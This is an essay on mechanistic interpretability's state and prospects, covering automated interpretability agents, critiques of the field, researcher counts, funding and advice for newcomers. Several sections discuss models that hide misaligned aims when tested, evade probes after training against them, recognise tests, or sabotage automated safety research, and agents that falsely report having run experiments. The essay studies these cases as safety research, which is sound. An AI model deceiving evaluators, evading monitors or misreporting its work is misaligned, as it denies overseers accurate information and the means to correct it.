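To find out whether different architectures learn the same algorithm, researchers could train several on the same text until they were about equally good at a task such as choosing between the names Mary and John to complete a sentence. Separate teams would explain each model, then test whether one algorithm predicts the effects of interventions in all of them, including changes to routing or stored state. If one does, findings about transformers may hold more generally; otherwise, researchers would have to start again with each new design.

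### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Language models have labelled neurons and latents since 2023. By 2026 they could also choose and run experiments, which might eventually let researchers examine far more of a model than they can by hand.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent searches earlier findings and proposes a hypothesis. A second agent chooses the data, model and measures, then writes and runs the experiment using a library of 32 interpretability methods. If the results aren't reliable, another agent revises the plan. The system keeps a record of findings and unanswered questions so that later runs don't repeat work.

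*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested how well agents can investigate models with sparse autoencoders, comparing ten agent set-ups with an expert baseline on 20 tasks. The best agents came close to the baseline at separating a target concept from similar ones, but did much worse at steering a model's output. They could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but often misread their own measurements. This is a serious weakness in a system that runs unattended, because each experiment depends on what the agent concluded from the last one.

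*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar gap in AI research in general. Agents did all the engineering in two projects without human help but made little progress on the research questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, got stuck in dead ends, handled flaws in the research design unimaginatively, lost track of resources and drifted from their instructions. The agents date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models may already do better.

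#### Checking what the agents find

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes several problems with testing an agent by giving it a problem that people have already solved and comparing the answers. An agent looked competitive on this test, but an agent may remember the published answer, and that answer may itself be incomplete. The paper proposes a check that tests how similarly the model's components function and needs no human explanation.

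Another approach is to check a study's code and data as well as its write-up. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built AI evaluators that do this, checking whether the experiments followed the plan, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the findings hold more widely. The evaluators agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

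The agreement figure is hard to interpret by itself. If 80% of the items deserved a pass, an evaluator that passed everything would agree just as often. The 51 extra problems are better evidence, and they show that human review isn't a perfect standard. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the evaluators' designers, gave the example of agents that claim to have run an ablation when their code shows they didn't. He also said that researchers don't yet have good tools for evaluating the evaluators.

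Barez and colleagues recommend that people check a random share of automated explanations, for example 5%. For a million latents, that would be 50,000 explanations, or about two years of full-time work at five minutes each. A random sample of 1,000 would give the average error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but would probably miss a rare mistake about a dangerous feature. They therefore also suggest planting features designed to fool the system and testing whether it detects them.

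Some people expect that weaker models can check stronger ones. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), tsogt bases this expectation on the hypothesis that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, developers could use an older model they trust to interpret a newer one. But the concepts that matter most for safety may exist only in the newer model.

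*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that progress depends on whether a computer can verify the results, and that simple automation may help only with safety problems whose goals people can state precisely. Finding a planted trigger is one such problem, but deciding whether a model is honest is much harder to specify.

In a good test, one team would first plant different mechanisms in some models, leave others unchanged, and give them all to an agent that has seen no description of them. The agent would have to find the planted mechanisms, report none in the unchanged models, and predict the effects of new interventions. It would then have to find an unknown mechanism in an ordinary model, and an independent team would use the agent's code to test its predictions. If the agent could do this repeatedly, and at a lower cost than human researchers, people would have good reason to trust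 it with parts of a model that nobody has time to examine.

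## Is the field under-explored relative to its importance?

A question can stay open because nobody has worked on it, because it is hard, or because few people want the answer, so the long lists of open questions don't by themselves show that mechanistic interpretability is a good field to enter. For the green-field claim to hold, the work must also matter for safety, few people must be doing it, and newcomers must be able to make progress easily.

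### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Suppose a model has aims its developers wouldn't accept and can tell they would retrain it if they found out. It then has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test. If it does this perfectly, it gives the same answers as a model with no hidden aims, so developers can't use the test to tell the two apart.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Let $D$ mean that the model hides its aims, $H$ that it doesn't, and $E$ the evidence:

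$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid H)}$$

If both kinds of model always pass, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the developers run. Even a check on the model's internals that is far from perfect can change the odds if it gives different readings for the two kinds of model. As an invented example, suppose one model in ten hides its aims, and a probe flags 60% of those models and 5% of the others. A flag then raises the probability that a model is hiding its aims from 10% to about 57%, and a clean reading lowers it to about 4.5%.

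Real models didn't hide this well, at least in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, Neel Nanda pointed out that a model has only about 100 layers, so it can take at most about 100 steps of reasoning before it writes a word. He thought the practical limit was more like 5 or 10. A model can notice a test in a few steps, but it needs many to work out what the testers want to see and how to hide a plan from them. It would probably have to write some of those steps down, where people could read them. The newest models can do more reasoning without writing it out, which weakens this protection and strengthens the case for studying their internals.

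Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for urgency in 2025, calling finding out what models think "a task of overriding importance". His reasons included the risk of deception and the difficulty of judging whether an AI system is sentient and deserves rights without seeing how it works. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, report that Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The case for urgency depends on that estimate, because a scan that arrives in 2035 can't inform a decision about a model released in 2027.

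### Are models too complex to explain from their parts?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach of mechanistic interpretability is mistaken. Meteorologists forecast the weather and psychologists explain decisions by studying larger patterns, rather than by following every molecule or adding up the contributions of single neurons. They do this because the behaviour of a complex system comes from a huge number of weak interactions between its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large AI models are such systems, and that their complexity makes them capable.

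They also argue that frontier models are too large for a short explanation to capture fully. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, its developers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out exceptions, and rare cases are often where a system does harm.

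This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a single behaviour can still have one. Claude Opus 4.6 is enormous, but one sentence explains why it sometimes answered English questions in Russian: some of its training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. The point about exceptions is harder to answer. It applies to any claim that a model will never do something, which is the kind of claim safety researchers would most like to make.

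Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, which they describe as more than a decade of short-lived excitement. Three of their examples are:

- In 2020, researchers found that the pixels highlighted by saliency maps barely changed when they set some of a model's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared.
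- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified did worse after a slight change in the task's format.

The saliency example is unfair to mechanistic interpretability, since Olah coined the name partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps. The other two examples are fair, and they match later findings that some labels fit only the strongest activations and some circuits fail on new prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That is now too strong, because Anthropic's researchers have since used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to show that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

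They recommend *representation engineering* instead, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. They have used this method in their own research, so they aren't neutral judges of it. Like mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering involves reading and changing a model's internals, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was much closer to this method than to tracing a circuit neuron by neuron.

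In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda defended work on small parts by comparing it to cell biology. Cells are tiny compared with a body, but chemotherapy works because it targets cells that divide quickly. He also noted that models, unlike most other complex systems, sometimes have a single direction for something as abstract as the economic forces in wartime Britain, which no atom corresponds to. He no longer trusts himself to predict which level of description will be best, so he wants the field to try several.

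### How complete an explanation has to be

In the late-2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda debated a related problem with several sceptics. One objected that an explanation can score highly and still leave out what makes a strong model better than a weaker one. The reconstruction of GPT-4's activations may have done this.

The sceptic illustrated this with a scale on which simple word statistics score 0 and GPT-4 scores 100. By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 scores about 98. An explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might then cover only abilities that weaker and less worrying models also have. The sceptic put the threshold for large models at about 99%. One of the best explanations of a single component at the time described an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words too readily. It accounted for 77% of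 what the head contributed, and a more specific version accounted for only 30–40%.

Nanda replied that a stronger model gets a few crucial things right that a weaker model gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, and that researchers can study those things directly. But he conceded that he would be much less optimistic if the field needed 99%. He was already pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one, which he thought would require something like 99.9%.

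By 2025 Nanda expected less from interpretability. Wiblin summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda doubts that any single method, including interpretability, will reliably show that a model isn't deceiving people. He wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, and thinks that finding deceptive models with even medium reliability would be very valuable.

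Wiblin objected that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Deception in a new model might also look different from anything they had seen in older ones. This objection rules out using interpretability as a guarantee, but not as one check among several. For example, a developer would still want to use the hypothetical probe above, even though it misses 40% of the models that hide their aims.

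So the first premise holds in a weaker form than many people assumed in 2024. Understanding a model's internals probably matters for safety, mainly because behaviour may become less informative, but it is unlikely to establish a model's aims by itself. This also weakens the green-field claim, because one useful safeguard among several justifies fewer researchers than the only solution would.

### How many people work on it

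The field's researchers are hard to count because people disagree about what belongs in it. In an interview, Wiblin described growth from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds in 2025, and Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred. Both figures are informal impressions.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a more systematic method for technical AI safety as a whole, which includes interpretability. It started from a spreadsheet of known organisations and estimated the number of full-time staff at each. The method misses organisations the compiler hasn't heard of, and readers pointed some out after publication.

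| Date | Who was counted | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Mechanistic interpretability researchers | A handful | Wiblin's description |
| 2022 | Full-time technical AI safety researchers | 300 | List of organisations |
| July 2025 | Mechanistic interpretability researchers | A couple of hundred | Nanda's impression |
| 2025 | Full-time technical AI safety researchers | 600 | List of organisations |

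We can only estimate the 2024 figure by interpolation. If "a handful" means five and "a couple of hundred" means 200, the field roughly doubled every year and had about 100 people in 2024, though the real number could easily have been half or twice that. Technical AI safety as a whole grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, so interpretability probably grew much faster than the rest of technical AI safety.

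The field looks small within machine learning but large within AI safety. Nanda has said that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect this kind of work. That is probably a figure of speech, but the true share may be even higher, since 200 people would be 1% of 20,000 and there are probably many more machine learning researchers than that. Within AI safety, 200 people would be a third of the 600 technical researchers. The real share is probably lower, because some interpretability researchers work at universities or companies that a list of safety organisations would leave out.

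Papers are even harder to count than people, because a search for the field's name would miss relevant work published under other names and include papers that may not belong. The introductory literature gives some idea of how young the field was in 2024. Bereska and Gavves presented their review that year as the first comprehensive one, and noted that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists.

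Training programmes can also expand a small field quickly. Nanda takes on about eight people every six months through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. If they all stay, this one mentor adds about 16 people a year, or 8% of a field of 200.

#### What the next person adds

The number of people matters because early workers usually take the best opportunities. A simple way to model this is to assume that the total value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of workers $n$:

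$$V(n) = k \ln n, \qquad \frac{dV}{dn} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $k$ stands for the importance of the field and how much progress is possible. One more person in a field of $n$ people adds $k/n$, so for the same $k$, a newcomer to a field of 5 adds 40 times as much as a newcomer to a field of 200.

The model leaves out some reasons why the drop may be smaller. Early researchers built tools and wrote tutorials that make later researchers more productive, and $k$ can rise, for example when AI models become more capable and their safety matters more. Nanda told Wiblin that there is now more to do and that it is much clearer which projects are useful. Even so, $k$ would have to be 40 times larger for a newcomer in 2025 to add as much as one did around 2020, and nothing in the field's results suggests an increase of that size.

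### Money from investors and a possible buyer

Private funding has also grown quickly, at least for the interpretability company Goodfire, which raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg put its total funding at $209 million.

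OpenAI later considered buying the company for at least four times that valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. A second Information article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes discussions of an acquisition or a partnership and says Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons.

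In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest will matter for Goodfire, which has taken money from one of OpenAI's main rivals and discussed a sale to OpenAI itself. If a few large developers own or fund most of the groups that can interpret a model's internals, outsiders will have trouble getting an independent check.

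These sums don't show how much anyone spends on interpretability for safety. A total for the field would have to include government spending, university grants and the budgets of the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are hard to separate from AI research in general. Some of Goodfire's money also pays for work with medical organisations such as the Mayo Clinic, and the company reports that it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. If findings like this hold up, the field is important for reasons unrelated to deceptive AI, and it can attract money without help from people worried about safety.

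Commercial work could get in the way of safety work. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during training. Nanda warned Wiblin that if developers train a model until a deception probe stops firing, the model may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect, rather than to stop being deceptive. Nanda expects checks on a model's internals to be hard to evade, partly because models currently get little feedback on whether they have evaded one. Training against a check would provide that feedback. Hallucination isn't deception, and Goodfire's result doesn't show that its model learned to evade a check, but a company that uses its interpretability tools to train a model needs separate tools to test it.

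### Why newcomers could start quickly

Interpretability research is cheaper than most research on large models because it usually starts with a model that someone else has trained. Many experiments run on a rented GPU. Free software such as TransformerLens gives researchers easy access to the activations of models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and nnsight lets them run some experiments on a hosted model with 405 billion.

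In one exercise Nanda recommends, a beginner makes a steering vector for happiness from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then has a language model rate whether the steered model's answers are happier. Published research uses both steps. The result comes within hours, so the beginner can find and fix mistakes quickly.

Newcomers also need less mathematics than many of them expect. Nanda told Wiblin that some people think they should take a mathematics degree first, because they assume such impressive systems depend on advanced ideas. He recommends fluency in linear algebra and a basic knowledge of probability, information theory and multivariable calculus. Researchers have not yet developed much deep theory, which makes it easier to start but leaves beginners with few ways to tell a real finding from an illusion.

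#### How Nanda's advice changed

Many of the problems on Nanda's 2022 list were about how tiny networks do simple tasks. In 2025 he told Wiblin that studying small algorithmic tasks was no longer very productive, though some people still did it. By then he mostly suggested work on behaviour that matters in real models, such as finding out why an open model misbehaves and using its internals to detect or fix the problem.

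He also recommends that beginners follow his team's rule of trying the simplest method first. He says people outside a large lab could have done an investigation like the one into Gemini and the shutdown script with an open model. That is good news for newcomers, but this kind of work has little to do with reverse engineering a network.

He still recommends a short timetable. In September 2025 he advised beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects lasting one to five days each. After that, they would move on to projects of one or two weeks. In December he added a note about his team's change of aim.

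AI tools have also made it easier to start. Nanda found his latest group of MATS researchers notably more productive than earlier ones and guessed that language models were the reason, though he admitted the group might just have been unusually good. He thinks these models help newcomers more than experts. But an AI agent working alone may soon be able to do anything a beginner can finish in a week with AI help, so the supply of easy problems for people could shrink even if nobody else enters the field.

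### Where the easy work was in 2024

The amount of easy work differed a lot between parts of the field. The slide deck *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from about early 2024, scores some of these parts out of ten. The scores are one researcher's opinions.

| Area | Easy work left | Difficulty | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits for single behaviours | 2 | 4 | Look for counterexamples to accepted ideas instead of tracing another circuit |
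| Grokking in small networks | 6 | 5 | Build small networks that behave in surprising ways |
| Sparse autoencoders | 10 | 9 | Borrow ideas from other fields, and have a plan beyond training more of them |

The comment that "far too many people" worked on circuits came at a time when the whole field may have had about 100 people. They were choosing one kind of project while other subjects, such as how features combine and why backup components take over when others fail, were marked as untouched. The field as a whole could therefore be short of researchers even though the project many beginners chose first was not.

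Sparse autoencoders were rated as the area with the most easy work left and also as the hardest, which looks contradictory. According to the slides, easy work existed but took creativity to find, and nobody outside Anthropic wanted to invest heavily in scaling up the method. On this account, much is left to discover, but a newcomer can't necessarily discover it with little effort or money.

Many newcomers followed this kind of advice. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* describes six months of work by the researcher who left the field around the end of 2024. The researcher built a tool at a hackathon for viewing circuits made of autoencoder latents, then worked on extending the method in Nanda's programme. The results were mediocre. The researcher looked for the circuit that makes a small Gemma model refuse requests and found almost nothing of interest. Others later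 confirmed that autoencoders trained on a model before its chat training don't capture the direction for refusal.

The researcher blames a lack of mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and above all low motivation, as well as the field's methods. The researcher had access to the field's best-known mentoring programme and was working on what looked like its most promising method, so the gains weren't easy to get even in good conditions. However, one person's experience can't show how often newcomers succeed.

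The same account also describes a drawback that the green-field claim leaves out. The researcher learned scepticism and how to get a first result quickly, but little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. Interpretability researchers also tended to choose questions that interested mainly each other. Someone who works in the field for a year and then leaves may therefore have less to show for it than someone who worked on evaluations for that year.

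### When a finding turns out to mean something else

Quick results are less valuable if many of them are wrong or misinterpreted. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from David Bau's group, which had found a way to edit a fact stored in a language model. After the edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and, when asked how to get there, gave train directions to Rome. This suggested that the researchers had found the stored fact and replaced it.

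Later work suggested instead that the edit had left the original fact in place but added a signal for Rome strong enough to drown out that fact and others. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could also answer "Rome".

The difference matters for safety because a developer might want to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model before releasing its weights. If the edit only suppresses the knowledge, someone with full control of the model can undo it fairly easily. Nanda still admires the original work, which helped to develop activation patching. Part of its conclusion still holds, since the model did apply the new location to related questions. He advises newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting results.

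This history and the work on group-operation networks, where each new team found a gap in the last explanation, suggest that checking published claims may be one of the better opportunities for newcomers. It requires only the same small models and free tools, and the claim to test is already written down. The researcher who left the field enjoyed this kind of work most and wanted to do more of it.

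### Would the same people do more good elsewhere?

Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to receive fewer resources because, even if it is useful, people who work on it can't also work on something else. They argue that safety plans should assume interpretability will fail. They think the field gets too much attention because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers favour it, and because its promise of a complete, tidy explanation appeals to researchers who like mathematics.

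Nanda partly agrees. He told Wiblin that interpretability probably attracts too many people compared with other AI safety work, because its puzzles are enjoyable and its teaching materials are better. He named two newer areas with fewer teaching materials: AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they have bad aims, and deliberately training misaligned models to study them. His agreement is significant because he leads an interpretability team and has spent years recruiting people into the field.

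He doesn't conclude that interpretability researchers should leave, because people aren't interchangeable. He thinks he would be much less effective in another field, since quick results motivate him and he enjoys these problems. He advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area of AI safety. He also thinks that AI safety as a whole, including interpretability, should be a much larger share of AI research. These views are consistent because a field can need more people and still be a worse choice for the next person than a more neglected one.

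Nanda also gives a reason to expect the balance to shift back. If AI systems take over more of the thinking and coding in research, computing power will become the main limit, because new chips and factories take years to build. Interpretability needs relatively little computing power, so automation might speed it up more than the training of new frontier models. The argument assumes people can trust the automated work, and Nanda points out that misaligned systems might sabotage it. Sabotage would be a bigger problem for interpretability than for fields with more objective results, because many of its conclusions still depend on judgement.

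Few critics want to abandon the field. The sceptic who argued for the 99% threshold in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* still called the field a reasonable bet for some resources, and Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that some exploration should continue. The dispute is about how many people should work on it. A precise answer would require estimating what one more researcher achieves in each area of AI safety, which would be very hard to measure.

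### Few workers and few answers

In 2024, mechanistic interpretability was under-explored both because it had few researchers, perhaps 100, and because it had few settled answers. Researchers disagreed about what a feature was and how to test a circuit.

The field's shortage of researchers is now much less clear. The field is still tiny compared with AI research overall, but it has hundreds of researchers, a company worth more than a billion dollars and, according to Nanda, a disproportionate share of newcomers to AI safety. People deciding which part of AI safety to join can no longer assume that interpretability is neglected.

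In 2024, many questions were open partly because hardly anyone had tried to answer them. Since then, capable teams with large budgets have spent years on how to divide a model into its real parts and how to check an explanation, but neither question has an accepted answer. That makes it more likely that the questions are hard or badly framed, and less likely that a newcomer will answer them with a few weeks of work on a small model.

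Some questions have had little attention, mainly because they are recent. Few people have studied why an agent fails over many steps, how experts and routers work together in newer models, or how often descriptions of a model's motives are false. These questions come closest to being as unexplored as the field was in 2024. But they are more expensive for a newcomer to study than a circuit in GPT-2 small, because they involve larger models and longer transcripts. The most important cases are also often in models whose internals only the developer can examine.
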